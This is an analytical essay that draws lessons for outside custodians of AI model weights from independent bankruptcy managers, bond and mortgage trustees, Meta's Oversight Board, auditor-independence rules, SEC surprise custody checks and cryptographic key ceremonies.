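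*In re General Growth Properties, Inc* (Gropper, 2009) required the lenders to show both that reorganisation was hopeless and that the companies had acted with bad intentions. Two of the lenders effectively conceded that reorganisation wasn't hopeless. Their real complaint was that the filings were premature, since the subsidiaries were solvent and most of the loans weren't due for a year or more. Judge Gropper answered that a company need not be insolvent to file and that nobody knew when the refinancing market would recover. The lenders had also known that they were lending to members of a group, and that a mall might need the group's help to repay its loan.

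The contracts gave the independent managers conflicting duties. One clause required them to consider only the interests of the subsidiary and its creditors, "to the extent permitted by law". Another gave them the duties of a director of a Delaware corporation. Under Delaware law, directors of a solvent company must act for the company and its shareholders, and the ultimate shareholder of each subsidiary was General Growth. The managers could therefore take the whole group's interests into account. The lenders had weakened their own case on this point by arguing that the filings were premature because the subsidiaries were solvent.

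A representative of some of the lenders testified that, from a lender's point of view, the independent board member was there to prevent a bankruptcy filing. Gropper replied that lenders were "mistaken" if they believed a manager could serve solely to vote no on a creditor's behalf.

The judge called General Growth's dismissal of two independent managers "admittedly surreptitious" but did not find that it amounted to bad faith. The company's documents didn't forbid the dismissals, and the new managers met the definition of independence. The lenders conceded that General Growth had not breached the documents. After reviewing the evidence, the two dismissed managers also accepted that the company had removed them properly. According to Vorys, another lender withdrew its motion after examining how the subsidiaries had authorised their filings.

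The two CSC managers whom General Growth replaced might have agreed to bankruptcy anyway. They still sat on the boards of some other subsidiaries, where they voted for it. The case therefore shows that a company could replace a manager who might refuse, but these two had not refused.

### A veto that belongs to the seat

The lenders had attached the veto to seats on the board. General Growth needed the consent of two independent managers, but not necessarily the two serving in February. A company that can replace the managers has a good chance of controlling the veto, even if it can't abolish their seats or fill them with its own executives.

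Suppose a company needs one outsider's consent and any qualified outsider has a 30 percent chance of agreeing. If the first outsider can keep the seat, the company has a 30 percent chance of getting its way. If it can replace anyone who refuses and try up to five people, its chance rises to

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 percent.

All five could be honest and independent. The company could improve its odds further by asking candidates about their general views on bankruptcy before appointing them. The same selection effect inflates credit ratings when issuers choose among honest agencies. Advice from ABI, the American Bankruptcy Institute, refers to it as "director shopping" and recommends letting the borrower replace an independent manager only for cause, with adequate notice.

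To protect the person holding the seat as well as the seat itself, a contract has to limit when the company can remove that person, give someone else a say in choosing the successor, and specify who can exercise the veto while the seat is vacant.

### What lenders asked for next

Lenders began asking for such terms before General Growth was out of bankruptcy. A plan filed in December 2009 covered 92 properties and about $9.7 billion of debt. Each subsidiary whose lender had settled would have two independent directors under the plan. According to Arnold & Porter's *General Growth Properties Project-Level Lenders Fare Well in GGP Bankruptcy Plan* (2009), the lender would get at least 15 business days' notice before the company replaced a director, and could object to the replacement on reasonable grounds.

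That right to object had a large gap, because the plan treated the lender as having consented whenever the new director came from a corporate services provider, as most independent directors do. Lenders had traditionally avoided controlling these directors for fear that a court might then hold them liable for what the borrower did, so they were reluctant to take full charge of the veto.

The plan also required directors to consider the subsidiary's own interests and its lender's, and to ignore the parent's. Under another term, General Growth's parent company would become liable for the whole loan if a subsidiary filed for bankruptcy again. That liability gives the parent a reason to avoid a filing, regardless of who holds the veto.

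Lenders have since restricted the removal of independent directors further. A sample clause in Law Insider, a database of contract terms, allows removal only after an "Independent Director Event", which contracts usually define to include misconduct, incapacity or no longer meeting the test of independence. The clause also requires the borrower to give the lender five business days' notice, with its reasons and the successor's name. The old director stays in office until the successor takes over, so the borrower can't act while the seat is empty.

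The case of First Brands, a maker of car parts, has exposed a weakness in this kind of protection. Three of its subsidiaries had borrowing facilities totalling $205 million, and their agreements required an independent manager from a nationally recognised provider. When the group went bankrupt in September 2025, the lenders alleged that, just before filing, it had replaced these managers with people who also sat on the parent companies' boards. The company answered that it had first amended the agreements to drop the requirement for a recognised provider. Such an amendment needed the independent managers' written consent, which the company claims to have obtained (Beeler and Roth, 2026, *Bankruptcy-Remote Structures Tested in First Brands Group Cases*).

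If the company is right, the outgoing managers signed away the rule that protected their seats. A removal clause protects outside managers only if the amendment clause makes it hard to change, and an outsider who earns a small fee from the company may not think hard about a routine-looking request for a signature. The lenders' challenge was still undecided when Beeler and Roth wrote. *Judge Lopez Denies Confirmation of FBG Debtors' Plan* (Salls, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the judge rejected the group's plan and said he would move its cases to Chapter 7, in which a trustee sells a company's assets.

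### The manager whom nobody asked

A paid outsider's veto did hold in a Chicago case. In 2020 the owner of an apartment building borrowed $26 million and agreed not to file for bankruptcy without an independent manager's consent. The owner hired the manager, Lisa Pierro, through a staffing company. In February 2024, the day before a hearing in the lender's foreclosure case, the owner filed for bankruptcy without asking her. The executive who signed the petition later testified that he did not recognize her name, although he had signed his own name in the operating agreement where hers was supposed to go.

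Pierro was no more attentive. She was a manager or director of more than 500 entities, so a 2,000-hour working year would leave at most four hours for each on average. She learned of the bankruptcy about two months later from a subpoena. She then resigned and backdated her letter to August 2022, when the borrower last paid the staffing company.

The court dismissed the bankruptcy anyway. In *In re 301 W North Avenue, LLC* (Cleary, 2025), the judge found that Pierro was still the manager on the day of the filing, so her consent was necessary. Her veto worked even though the borrower had stopped paying for her services 18 months earlier and she hadn't known there was anything to refuse. It worked because a filing without her consent was invalid and a lender with more than $30 million at stake was willing to go to court. The borrower had appealed by the time Jones Day published *Chapter 11 Filing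 Without Consent of Independent Director Dismissed as Unauthorized* (2025), which describes rulings on such restrictions as mixed.

Judge Cleary upheld the clause because it required Pierro to consider the company's interests along with its creditors'. Courts have struck down vetoes that served only the lender. In one case, the lender held the veto and had no duty to consider the borrower. In another, the lender held a "golden share" bought for one dollar. These rulings protect a legal right to seek bankruptcy, so they may not apply to vetoes over other decisions.

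Having the lender pay the independent manager doesn't solve the problem either. In the 1997 Kingston Square case, a director appointed and paid by the lender's side refused to approve a bankruptcy, even though foreclosure would have wiped out the borrower's investors. The judge said he was independent "in name only". The borrower had already bypassed him by arranging for friendly creditors to force it into bankruptcy, and the court let the case go ahead.

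### Bond trustees before and after a default

Some of the lenders in the General Growth case were trusts that held pools of mortgages for investors and had a bank as trustee. Trustees are also standard for corporate bonds. A bond can have thousands of owners who don't know one another, so the issuer chooses and pays a bank to act for them as trustee under a contract called an indenture.

In the 1930s an SEC study directed by William O. Douglas found that many trustees had done little for bondholders when issuers defaulted. Congress responded with the Trust Indenture Act of 1939, which still governs most corporate bonds sold to the American public.

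Under the Act, a trustee is liable before a default only for duties that the indenture spells out, such as keeping records and passing on payments. It can generally rely on the issuer's certification that the issuer is meeting its obligations. After a default, the trustee must use its powers with the care and skill of a prudent person looking after their own affairs. It must also tell bondholders about defaults it knows of, normally within 90 days, and the indenture can't excuse it from liability for negligence.

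Courts have narrowly interpreted a bond trustee's duties before a default. In *Elliott Associates v. J. Henry Schroder Bank & Trust* (1988), a trustee let an issuer redeem its bonds after giving the trustee less notice than the indenture required. An investor complained that this had cost bondholders an interest payment. A federal appeals court ruled for the trustee, holding that before a default the trustee owed bondholders little beyond what the indenture said, apart from a duty to avoid conflicts of interest.

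Under the Act's own rule, a bank has a conflict if, for instance, it also lends to the issuer or is trustee for certain other bonds of the same issuer. The issuer's fee doesn't count as a conflict. Since 1990 the rule has applied only after a default, when the trustee has 90 days to remove the conflict or resign. This keeps costs down, because most bonds never default and most trustees never do more than clerical work. But it leaves a conflicted trustee in place while trouble is building, and any replacement has to learn the job in the middle of a crisis.

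Bond trustees are nevertheless better protected from dismissal by the issuer that pays them than General Growth's managers were. Under a typical indenture, the issuer can remove the trustee only for a specific reason, such as the trustee's insolvency. Owners of a majority of the bonds, whose interests the trustee protects, can remove it at any time.

### Mortgage trustees after 2008

The financial crisis tested trustees on a much larger scale. When a bank sold mortgage securities, the loans went into a trust, and the seller of the loans promised that they met certain standards and had to buy back any that didn't. A trustee had the right to enforce this promise for investors. Millions of loans went bad, and many of those had never met the standards, but trustees forced few sellers to buy loans back unless investors pushed.

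The contracts gave trustees little reason to do more. Suppose a trustee earns 0.01 percent a year on a $1 billion pool, or $100,000, and examining the loan files and suing the seller would cost $5 million. If the lawsuit recovered $50 million, the money would go to the investors. An investor with 2 percent of the securities would receive only $1 million, so it wouldn't pay for the lawsuit either, though one with 25 percent might pay because it would receive $12.5 million. Contracts commonly let investors with 25 percent of the votes direct the trustee to act if they agreed to cover its costs, but investors often had no easy way to find one another.

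Trustees could get results when large investors organised. In 2011, after a group of big institutions pressed it to act, Bank of New York Mellon negotiated an $8.5 billion settlement for 530 trusts that held loans from Countrywide, a lender Bank of America had bought. Some investors objected that Bank of New York Mellon had a conflict of its own, because Bank of America had promised to cover some of the trustee's liabilities.

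In 2014 BlackRock, PIMCO and other investors sued six of the largest trustee banks over more than 2,000 trusts. They alleged that the banks had ignored obvious breaches, partly to avoid offending the companies that brought them business. The trustee's fee usually came out of the mortgage payments, so in a sense investors paid it, but the arranger of the deal chose the trustee and would choose again for the next deal.

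The trustees had strong defences. Later that year a federal appeals court held that the Trust Indenture Act didn't cover many of these trusts because of their legal form, and that investors had to prove their claims "loan-by-loan and trust-by-trust". Bank of New York Mellon won an early trial in Ohio. Wells Fargo settled claims over its trusts for about $43 million, a small sum compared with the losses. In 2023 New York's highest court ruled, in *IKB International v. Wells Fargo*, that the contracts in that case gave trustees no general duty to pursue sellers before an event of default.

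The definition of an event of default made matters worse. Under many contracts, a failure by the loan servicer became an event of default only after someone had sent it a formal notice and it had failed to fix the problem. The trustee was often the obvious party to send the notice, but sending it could trigger wider and costlier duties for the trustee. Judges disagreed about whether a trustee could benefit from not sending it.

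### "We did what the contract asked"

Most of these managers and trustees could point to their contracts in their defence. This has usually worked legally, and it has some moral force. Nobody paid CSC's managers to investigate 150 malls. It would be unfair to expect a trustee to spend 50 times its annual fee on work its contract didn't mention, with no assurance of getting the money back.

The defence fails for an outsider who ignores a duty that the contract or the law imposes. The director in Kingston Square owed duties to the borrower's investors and ignored those duties to please the side that paid him. A trustee that knew of a default and did nothing would be in a similar position. So much of the mortgage litigation depended on what trustees knew for this reason, which also meant that a trustee had little to gain from looking closely.

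The two parties who write the hiring contract also both prefer narrow duties for the outsider. The borrower or arranger wants someone cheap who won't cause delays, and the supplier wants little work and little liability. Cogency Global, which supplies independent managers, says on its website that it looks out for language that may increase the manager's role or responsibility, as a careful business would. A lender or investor who relies on the outsider would therefore have to insist on wider duties. Many of General Growth's lenders seem to have assumed that the independent managers would protect them, when the contracts only required the managers' signatures.

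### Terms for a custodian's contract

A custodian of model weights could end up with equally limited duties unless the contract says otherwise. The contract should list the requests that the custodian must refuse and require it to investigate any other request before agreeing. The company should have to pay for that investigation in advance, perhaps through a prepaid fund like the one behind Meta's Oversight Board. The duty to investigate shouldn't begin only when the custodian already knows that something is wrong, because that gives the custodian a reason not to look for problems.

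The company should be able to remove a custodian only for listed causes, and never while a request is pending. An outside body should get notice with reasons, approve the successor and consent to any change in these terms. First Brands suggests that the custodian's own consent to a change isn't enough. The old custodian should keep the key share until the successor takes over. A key share still works after a dismissal, which gives a custodian an advantage over a manager, whose signature has no effect after removal. A clause requiring the custodian to return the share on demand would remove that advantage.

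Someone must also be able to enforce the contract. In Chicago the lender was watching, had money at stake and could go to court. The public cannot enforce a private contract between an AI company and its custodian, so the contract would have to give that right to a named outsider, such as a regulator or an independent non-profit. It would also have to give that outsider a way to find out when the company had opened the weights without permission, since this, unlike a forbidden bankruptcy filing, creates no public record.

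## Meta's Oversight Board: a company-funded body that can overrule the company

A company that pays an outsider in advance can't punish a refusal by cutting off the money, at least until the advance runs out. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, paid in advance for its Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who can overrule its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. According to Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its "supreme court"* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg proposed the Board amid intense criticism of Meta's handling of hate speech and misinformation. The Board began work in 2020 and has ruled against Meta many times since.

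### Money that Meta can't take back

In 2019 Facebook, as Meta was then called, committed $130 million to a trust. Lawfare reports that this was meant to fund the Board for six years. The trust owns the company that runs the Board, handles the payroll, and reviews the annual budget, according to Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019).

Under the trust agreement, reproduced in the Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), Meta can't revoke the trust. If the trustees decide the trust can no longer fulfil its purpose, the remaining money goes to organisations that protect free expression. Meta has a say in which ones, but it would get nothing back by closing the Board.

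Meta can, however, withhold later funding. The bank that serves as corporate trustee may recommend a further payment, and Meta can accept or reject the recommendation in its "sole and absolute discretion". The trust agreement doesn't oblige Meta to keep the Board operating, though Meta may have made separate binding pledges.

Meta also appoints the individual trustees, who must number between three and eleven. Each earns $200,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, and the chair earns $220,000. Meta can, without giving a reason, direct a trustee to resign around the end of the trustee's first two years and every three years after that. A trustee who hopes for another three-year term therefore depends on Meta for at least $600,000 in pay. The trustees have a legal duty to serve the trust's purpose, which includes protecting the Board's independent judgment, but Meta can replace them much as General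 Growth replaced its independent managers.

The trustees need Meta's consent to amend the agreement, set up another company or move the money to a different trust. They also need it to invest in anything other than one US government money-market fund. Some of these controls probably exist to prevent waste, but they also make it hard for the Board to find other customers unless Meta agrees.

### Who chooses and removes the members

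Meta chose the Board's first co-chairs, and together they chose the other initial members. Under the charter published by the Oversight Board (2023), a committee of the Board now selects new members and the trustees formally appoint them. Meta and the public can propose candidates, but in practice Meta has done more than propose. When three members joined, a Meta vice-president said the company had worked with the Board to "identify and select" them, according to Adgully's *Meta appoints new members in its Oversight Board*.

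The trustees can remove a member early for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision about content. Most evaluators inside AI companies seem to have weaker protection than this. However, the trust can decline to reappoint a member at the end of a term, and a member whose views had annoyed Meta might find it hard to prove that those views were the reason.

The trust pays the members through its company, so Meta can't cut the pay of a member who votes against it. Each member reportedly receives a six-figure sum for part-time work.

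### Which rulings bind Meta

According to Meta, the Board's ruling on an individual post is binding unless carrying it out would break the law. In one case, Meta had left up a deepfake video of a British politician, and the Board found that Facebook should remove it because it contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*). Meta has also promised to apply rulings to identical posts where this is technically and operationally feasible (Facebook, *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board*, 2019).

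Recommendations about Meta's rules are advisory. Meta has to answer them, but it can say no.

Even for the Board's binding decisions, which concern individual content, Meta commits in the trust agreement only that it and its platforms "intend to follow" them. A Facebook user may be unable to enforce a Board ruling in court, unlike the lender in the Chicago bankruptcy case.

### How often the Board overrules Meta

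The Board decided 20 cases by the end of 2021 and overturned Meta's decision in 14 of them. Users sent it more than a million appeals in that period, and it picked a few that raised difficult questions, so the 70 percent overturn rate doesn't mean that Meta gets most of its decisions wrong. Meta also often reverses its decision once the Board shows an interest in a case, which suggests that some of the overturned decisions were mistakes it was happy to correct. By April 2026 the Board had reviewed more than 200 cases, according to Tech Brew.

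There is no well-known case of Meta openly refusing to carry out a binding ruling. Its record on recommendations is more mixed. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* reports that Meta has implemented 75 percent, or roughly 245 if the same total applies. That percentage gives every recommendation equal weight, whether it asks for a clearer message to users or a change in how Meta treats heads of government.

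A 2023 case about Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, involved both kinds of decision. He had threatened his political opponents with violence in a Facebook video, which Meta left up as newsworthy. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video, and Meta did. The Board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months, but Meta declined, saying this would be inconsistent with its policies. Suspending the leader of a country where Facebook was hugely popular could have hurt Meta much more than removing one video.

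### The ruling on Donald Trump

On January 6, 2021, while rioters were inside the US Capitol, President Trump posted a video and a written statement that praised them. Facebook removed both and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block indefinitely. Two weeks later it asked the Board to decide whether this was right.

In May, the Board ruled that Facebook had been justified in suspending Trump, since his posts had broken Facebook's rules during continuing violence. But it objected to the "indeterminate and standardless penalty" of an indefinite suspension, which appeared nowhere in those rules. It gave Facebook six months to review the case and choose a penalty consistent with the rules for other users.

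Facebook had apparently hoped that the Board would make the decision for it. The Board refused, saying that Facebook "seeks to avoid its responsibilities" by applying a vague penalty and then referring the case to the Board. This was unusually blunt public criticism from a body that Facebook had created and funded only 18 months earlier.

In June Facebook announced a two-year suspension of Trump's accounts, counted from January 7, along with new penalties for public figures during unrest. It also said it would fully implement 15 of the Board's 19 recommendations. Meta restored the accounts in early 2023.

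The ruling shows that the Board was willing to embarrass Facebook over the company's most closely watched decision to date. It is weaker evidence that Facebook would obey an order it strongly disliked, because the Board didn't order it to readmit Trump or ban him for life, and Facebook could have complied by imposing almost any penalty it was prepared to explain. Trump was also out of office. The balance of power had changed by January 2025, when he returned to the White House and Meta agreed to pay about $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension.

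### What the Board can't see or decide

The Board depends on Meta for most of the facts about how Meta's platforms work. In the Trump case, it asked Facebook 46 questions, and Facebook declined to answer seven and only partly answered two. Some of the unanswered questions were about whether Facebook's design had made Trump's posts more visible.

One of Facebook's answers to the Board was misleading. Facebook said that cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal, affected only a "small number of decisions". The Wall Street Journal later revealed, using leaked information, that the programme covered millions of users. After learning this from the newspaper, the Board complained publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

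The charter also limits what the Board can decide. The Board has no binding say over Meta's content rules, the ranking of posts or how many moderators Meta employs, although these affect far more people than any single post does. It can't give itself more power, because amending the charter requires Meta's consent. An amendment also needs a majority of both the trustees and the Board's members, so Meta can't rewrite the charter alone.

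### The moderation changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its American fact-checking programme and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. He argued that the old approach had led to "too much censorship". Meta did not ask the Board for an advisory opinion first, and the charter did not require it to.

The Board responded in April 2025 by sharply criticising Meta for acting "hastily", according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. It could still order Meta to remove or restore particular posts, but it couldn't bring back the fact-checkers.

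Meta replaced them with Community Notes, in which users write corrections and other users rate them. According to Tech Brew, this produced only 900 published notes in the United States in six months, while fact-checkers labelled about 35 million posts in the European Union. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since one fact-check can label many copies of the same claim. Meta did consult the Board about introducing Community Notes elsewhere. In March 2026 the Board warned that they were not a proper substitute for fact-checking and that expanding them globally could pose serious risks to human rights. FinanzNachrichten's *Meta* (2026) reports that by September Meta was planning to test them in 16 Latin American countries, and that the Board again warned of the risks.

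### Cuts and a reprieve in 2026

Meta had added $150 million to the trust in 2022 and in 2024 committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cited unnamed sources who said that Meta had told members it might stop paying after 2028. It had already cut funding significantly that year and signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028. Staff were expecting more layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases. (The cuts don't necessarily break the 2024 commitment, because the Board may previously have received more than $30 million a year.)

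The sources said the two sides were discussing several options, including a split in which the trust would create a new body to do similar work for other technology companies. Under the trust agreement, the trustees would need Meta's consent to set up such a company.

In May the Board announced that Meta would fund it through 2028, and CNA reported that the new funding was $13 million. If Meta pays every commitment in full, its contributions since 2019 will total at least $383 million. But the latest amount is less than half of the $30 million a year that Meta committed to in 2024, so the Board will probably have to operate on a much smaller budget unless the trust has substantial savings. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza, one of the Board's co-chairs, thanked Meta for its leadership and said the Board would share its lessons with AI developers.

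The Board has continued to criticise Meta publicly. In October the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement on Meta's handling of an Instagram account called "No Kings" and of elections in Brazil. They said Meta must make its enforcement around elections more transparent and consistent, according to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026).

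Meta took in about $164 billion in 2024, so $30 million is less than two hours' revenue. Platformer mentions Meta's need to cut costs as it spends heavily on AI, and that may be the official reason. But the saving is so small that the cuts probably have more to do with how much Meta still values the Board.

### Cheap and costly refusals

Prepaid money may have let the Board refuse Meta, or Meta may have tolerated the refusals because each did it so little harm.

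The readings are compatible because they explain the behaviour of different people. Prepaid money affects whether the Board dares to refuse. Suppose the Board costs $30 million a year, and a harsh ruling makes Meta 10 percentage points less likely to renew its funding. If Meta pays each year, the ruling creates an expected loss of $3 million next year. If the trust already holds four years' money, the Board loses nothing until the fifth year, when Meta's anger may have faded and some of the members will have left. The Board had about four years of its original funding period left in May 2021, and it has a little over two years of funding left in late 2026.

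The cost of a ruling affects whether Meta obeys. Suppose defying the Board would cost Meta $50 million in bad publicity and lost trust. Meta will obey an order to restore a photograph, which costs it almost nothing, but it would be much less likely to obey one that cost it $500 million in advertising, even if the Board's funding were secure. An AI company's chief executive who urgently wants access to a model's weights may likewise have more to lose by obeying an outside custodian than by defying it.

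The record fits the second reading better on obedience. Meta complied when the Board's power was binding and the stakes were low, and kept the right to refuse when the stakes were higher. It refused to suspend Hun Sen, and it changed its moderation rules in 2025 without consulting the Board. But low stakes for Meta don't explain why the Board's members were willing to criticise it so openly. The trust seems to have helped. In March 2026, shortly before the reports that its future funding was in doubt, the Board warned against expanding Community Notes, which a body desperate to please Meta would be unlikely to do. Its members may also care more about their reputations than about a part-time salary.

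A binding ruling that cost Meta substantial money would provide better evidence. The Board has never had the power to make many such rulings, so the long record of compliance with its rulings can't settle the matter. Researchers could also check whether the Board overturned Meta less often, or chose safer cases, in the months before each funding decision in 2022, 2024 and 2026. They would need to know which cases the Board turned down, since a timid board could avoid conflict by declining cases. Meta's internal messages might show whether anyone proposed the 2026 cuts in response to the Board's criticism the year before, or whether the cuts were only part of the company's wider retreat from moderation.

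Comparing the Board with a body that lacks prepaid funding would also help. Appeals Centre Europe, which the Oversight Board's trust helped set up with a grant, settles disputes between users and platforms under EU law. It charges platforms a fee for each case, and its decisions don't bind them. If the centre has spent the grant and still rules against platforms as readily as the Board does on similar posts, prepayment probably matters less than it seems. If it becomes more lenient as it comes to depend on fees, that would support funding oversight bodies in advance. The comparison is imperfect, though, because EU law requires platforms to pay these fees, which gives the centre some protection.

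## Auditors who also hold keys

An evaluator that holds a key share for an AI company's model weights and later audits who used them has to judge its own approvals. A company looking for outside custodians may think first of the evaluators who test its models, since they understand the technology and have kept its secrets before. Paying an evaluator in advance, as Meta paid its Oversight Board, wouldn't solve the problem, because the evaluator would still have its own approvals to defend.

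Accountants have dealt with this problem for decades. Their codes generally don't let an auditor hold the assets of a company it audits.

### Why holding assets counts as management

Managers decide how to use a company's assets and keep them safe, and auditors check what the managers did. An auditor that looks after an asset for the company is doing part of the managers' job. If the auditor stores a client's gold in its own vault and some goes missing, it has to decide whether to report a loss that may be its own fault.

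The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) covers other work for audit clients in *Nonattest Services* (2024), part of the code of ethics for its members. *Nonattest Services* describes management responsibilities as leading and directing a company, including making significant decisions about the control of its money, staff and physical or intangible resources. Model weights are an intangible resource. The management responsibilities it lists include having custody of a client's assets, acting as its escrow agent and maintaining its internal controls. Authority to approve transactions also counts, even if the auditor never uses it.

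Holding one key share of five may be enough to give an auditor a conflict of interest, even though it can't open the weights alone. AICPA's *Code of Professional Conduct* (2026) forbids auditors to take responsibility for co-signing a client's cheques, "even if only in emergency situations", although a co-signer can't pay out money alone. Under PCAOB's *ET Section 100*, an audit firm also can't be a client's voting trustee, someone who holds shareholders' stock and votes on their behalf. In both cases, a share in the decision is enough to create the conflict.

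An auditor who also acts as an outside custodian has its own decisions to defend, so the self-review threat is just as serious as for an auditor who helps to run the company. The objection that custodians restrain managers rather than do their work has some force, because accountants also worry that an auditor who helps to run a company will come to see things as its managers do. A custodian who keeps refusing the chief executive may be in little danger of that.

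### What three codes forbid and allow

The AICPA's rule is the simplest. An auditor can't have custody of a client's funds, securities or other assets, and no safeguard makes this acceptable. The auditor also can't be the only keeper of a client's records, provide security or back-ups for them, or run the client's disaster recovery. These limits cover non-financial systems too. The auditor may keep copies of records that support its work, and may borrow the originals for some services if it returns them when the work ends, or at least once a year. An accounting firm that gave a formal opinion on an AI company's access controls therefore probably couldn't also hold one of the keys.

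The Government Accountability Office (GAO) writes standards for audits of American public programmes. The latest revision, *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), took effect in December 2025. GAO's *Independence* gives custody as an example of a management participation threat, the risk that an auditor who takes on management's role will lose objectivity. Auditors must judge how serious each threat is and apply safeguards where needed, such as having another organisation redo part of the work. But GAO's separate rules on non-audit services treat management responsibilities, including custody, as a conflict that no safeguard can resolve.

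GAO's standards also treat an auditor's independence as impaired when a law forces it into a conflicting role, such as a voting seat on the board of the body it audits. The auditor then has to modify its statement that it followed the standards. By this reasoning, if Congress made one organisation both the custodian and the auditor of an AI company's weights, the conflict would remain.

IESBA's international code lets accountants hold a client's assets if the law permits it, but they must ask where the assets came from, keep them separate from the firm's own, use them only for their intended purpose and be ready to account for them at any time. Even then, IESBA (2025) warns of a self-interest threat. The rules for auditors are stricter and bar a firm from taking on any management responsibility for a company it audits, including controlling the company's bank accounts or being the sole keeper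 of its data. An accounting firm can therefore hold assets for one client and audit another, but it can't do both for the same client.

IESBA has separate standards for assurance work on subjects other than a company's accounts, and these would probably cover an audit of AI safety. They bar the auditor from taking on management responsibilities related to the subject under review. Holding a key share would clearly be related to an audit of who used the weights, though perhaps not to a study of the company's energy use.

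None of these codes applies to METR or Apollo Research, which aren't accounting firms. Any rules for AI auditors would need a similar ban or a good reason to omit it.

### Forty approvals and one audit

Suppose a firm holds one share of a three-of-five key. In one year the firm approves 40 requests and refuses five. The company then hires it to audit whether access to the weights was proper. The audit could find several kinds of fault:

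| Finding | Who is at fault |
|---|---|
| An engineer used the weights for something the request didn't mention | The company, and perhaps the firm if it set loose limits |
| A request lacked the required safety review, but the firm approved it | The firm, and the company for sending it |
| The stated purpose was false, and a phone call would have exposed it | The company and the firm |
| The firm refused a legitimate request and delayed a security repair | The firm |
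| The company opened the weights with only two approvals | The company |

The firm could report the last finding with an easy conscience, but most of the others would embarrass it.

It wouldn't need to lie to protect itself. Say that three of its 40 approvals were mistakes and the audit examines ten of the 40 files. A random sample misses all three mistakes if they are among the 30 files it leaves out, and the chance of that is

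(30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) ≈ 41 percent.

A firm that reviews its own approvals can leave the ones it regrets out of a ten-file sample and still report truthfully on the files it chose. Having an outsider draw the sample would prevent this, but the firm would still judge whether each approval in it was a mistake, and it presumably thought all of them were right at the time.

The firm can also spread the blame. If a request needs three approvals and four custodians approve a bad one, each can say it would have passed without them. None can say this if exactly three approved. An independent auditor could criticise all four, but a firm that was one of them has a reason to blame the system instead.

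The custody fee makes this worse. Suppose the firm earns $300,000 for the audit and $1 million a year for custody, with four years left on the custody contract. If admitting its three mistakes creates a 25 percent chance of losing that contract, the expected cost is

0.25 × 4 × $1 million = $1 million,

or more than three times the audit fee. GAO sees a self-interest threat even without a future contract, whenever an audit organisation discovers a significant error in its own earlier work. An auditor with no key share might still worry about losing the next audit, but it would have no custody business to lose and no past approvals to explain.

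### Surprise checks after Madoff

Financial regulators usually require one party to hold the assets and another to check that they are there. The SEC's custody rule applies to investment advisers who hold their clients' money or securities, or who have the authority to take them. These advisers must generally keep the assets with a bank, broker or similar institution. Once a year, an independent accountant checks the assets without warning, on a date that the accountant chooses and that must vary from year to year.

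The adviser pays for these checks and can dismiss a strict accountant, so the issuer-pays conflict remains, but the rule limits the adviser's power by requiring the accountant to report to the SEC. An accountant who finds a material discrepancy must tell the SEC within one business day. If the accountant resigns or the adviser dismisses it, the accountant has four business days to send the SEC a statement explaining any problems with the scope or procedures of its work.

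Before Bernard Madoff's fraud came to light in December 2008, his own firm claimed to hold the securities it managed and sent clients their statements, so there was no outside custodian who could have told them that the trades had never happened. The firm's auditor was a practice with one active accountant, David Friehling, who had money invested with Madoff and later pleaded guilty to fraud.

A year later the SEC tightened the rule to require stronger outside checks, but it still let advisers hold client assets themselves. If an adviser or a related company acts as custodian, the accountant who makes the surprise check generally has to be registered with the PCAOB and subject to its regular inspections. The custodian also needs a yearly report on its controls from an accountant who meets the same requirements.

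Surprise checks would suit key custody well. On a random day, an auditor could ask each custodian to prove that it still has its share, and compare the custodian's record of approvals with the log of the machine that unlocks the weights. If the log showed 43 openings and the custodians had records of only 40 approvals, someone would have to explain the other three. The check could miss a theft, though, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place. Madoff's clients didn't face this limit, since a stolen bond would be missing from the vault.

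### Witnessing a key without holding it

The internet's security industry separates these roles in its own way. Certificate authorities are companies that vouch for websites' identities, and browsers trust a website's certificate because it traces back to a root key that the authority controls. Anyone who misuses the root key can impersonate almost any site. Authorities therefore create root keys in a secured room, where several people must act together and follow a written script.

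Under the industry's rules, a qualified auditor must watch this key ceremony, or the authority must record all of it on video. The auditor then reports whether the staff followed the script and protected the key. The authority pays the auditor, who keeps no part of the key and has no say in its later use.

A well-run key ceremony shows only that the key was safe when it was created. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that had outside audits, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. They could get DigiNotar's own systems to sign the certificates, so they didn't need to steal the keys. Likewise, an auditor who watched an AI company lock up its weights would know little about what happened after staff unlocked them.

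ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses, also gives outsiders a part in using its root key, which lets computers check that the answer to an address lookup is genuine. About four times a year, staff use the key at a ceremony in which volunteers take part. ICANN selects these volunteers from the internet community. Each of the two sites in the United States has seven keyholders, whose metal keys open boxes containing the smart cards that activate the signing device. At least three of the seven keyholders are needed. Another seven volunteers hold shares of a backup.

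ICANN doesn't pay the keyholders for their time, though it can cover their travel. An outside accounting firm, not the keyholders, audits the system. The ceremonies have run since 2010, so unpaid outsiders can evidently do this kind of work reliably for a long time.

ICANN's keyholders have had an easier job than an AI company's custodians would. A keyholder approves a routine that ICANN has published in advance and streams on video, and nobody at ICANN has much to gain from using the key in a way the keyholders would refuse. Forty requests a year would also be a lot for volunteers, especially if each needed investigation.

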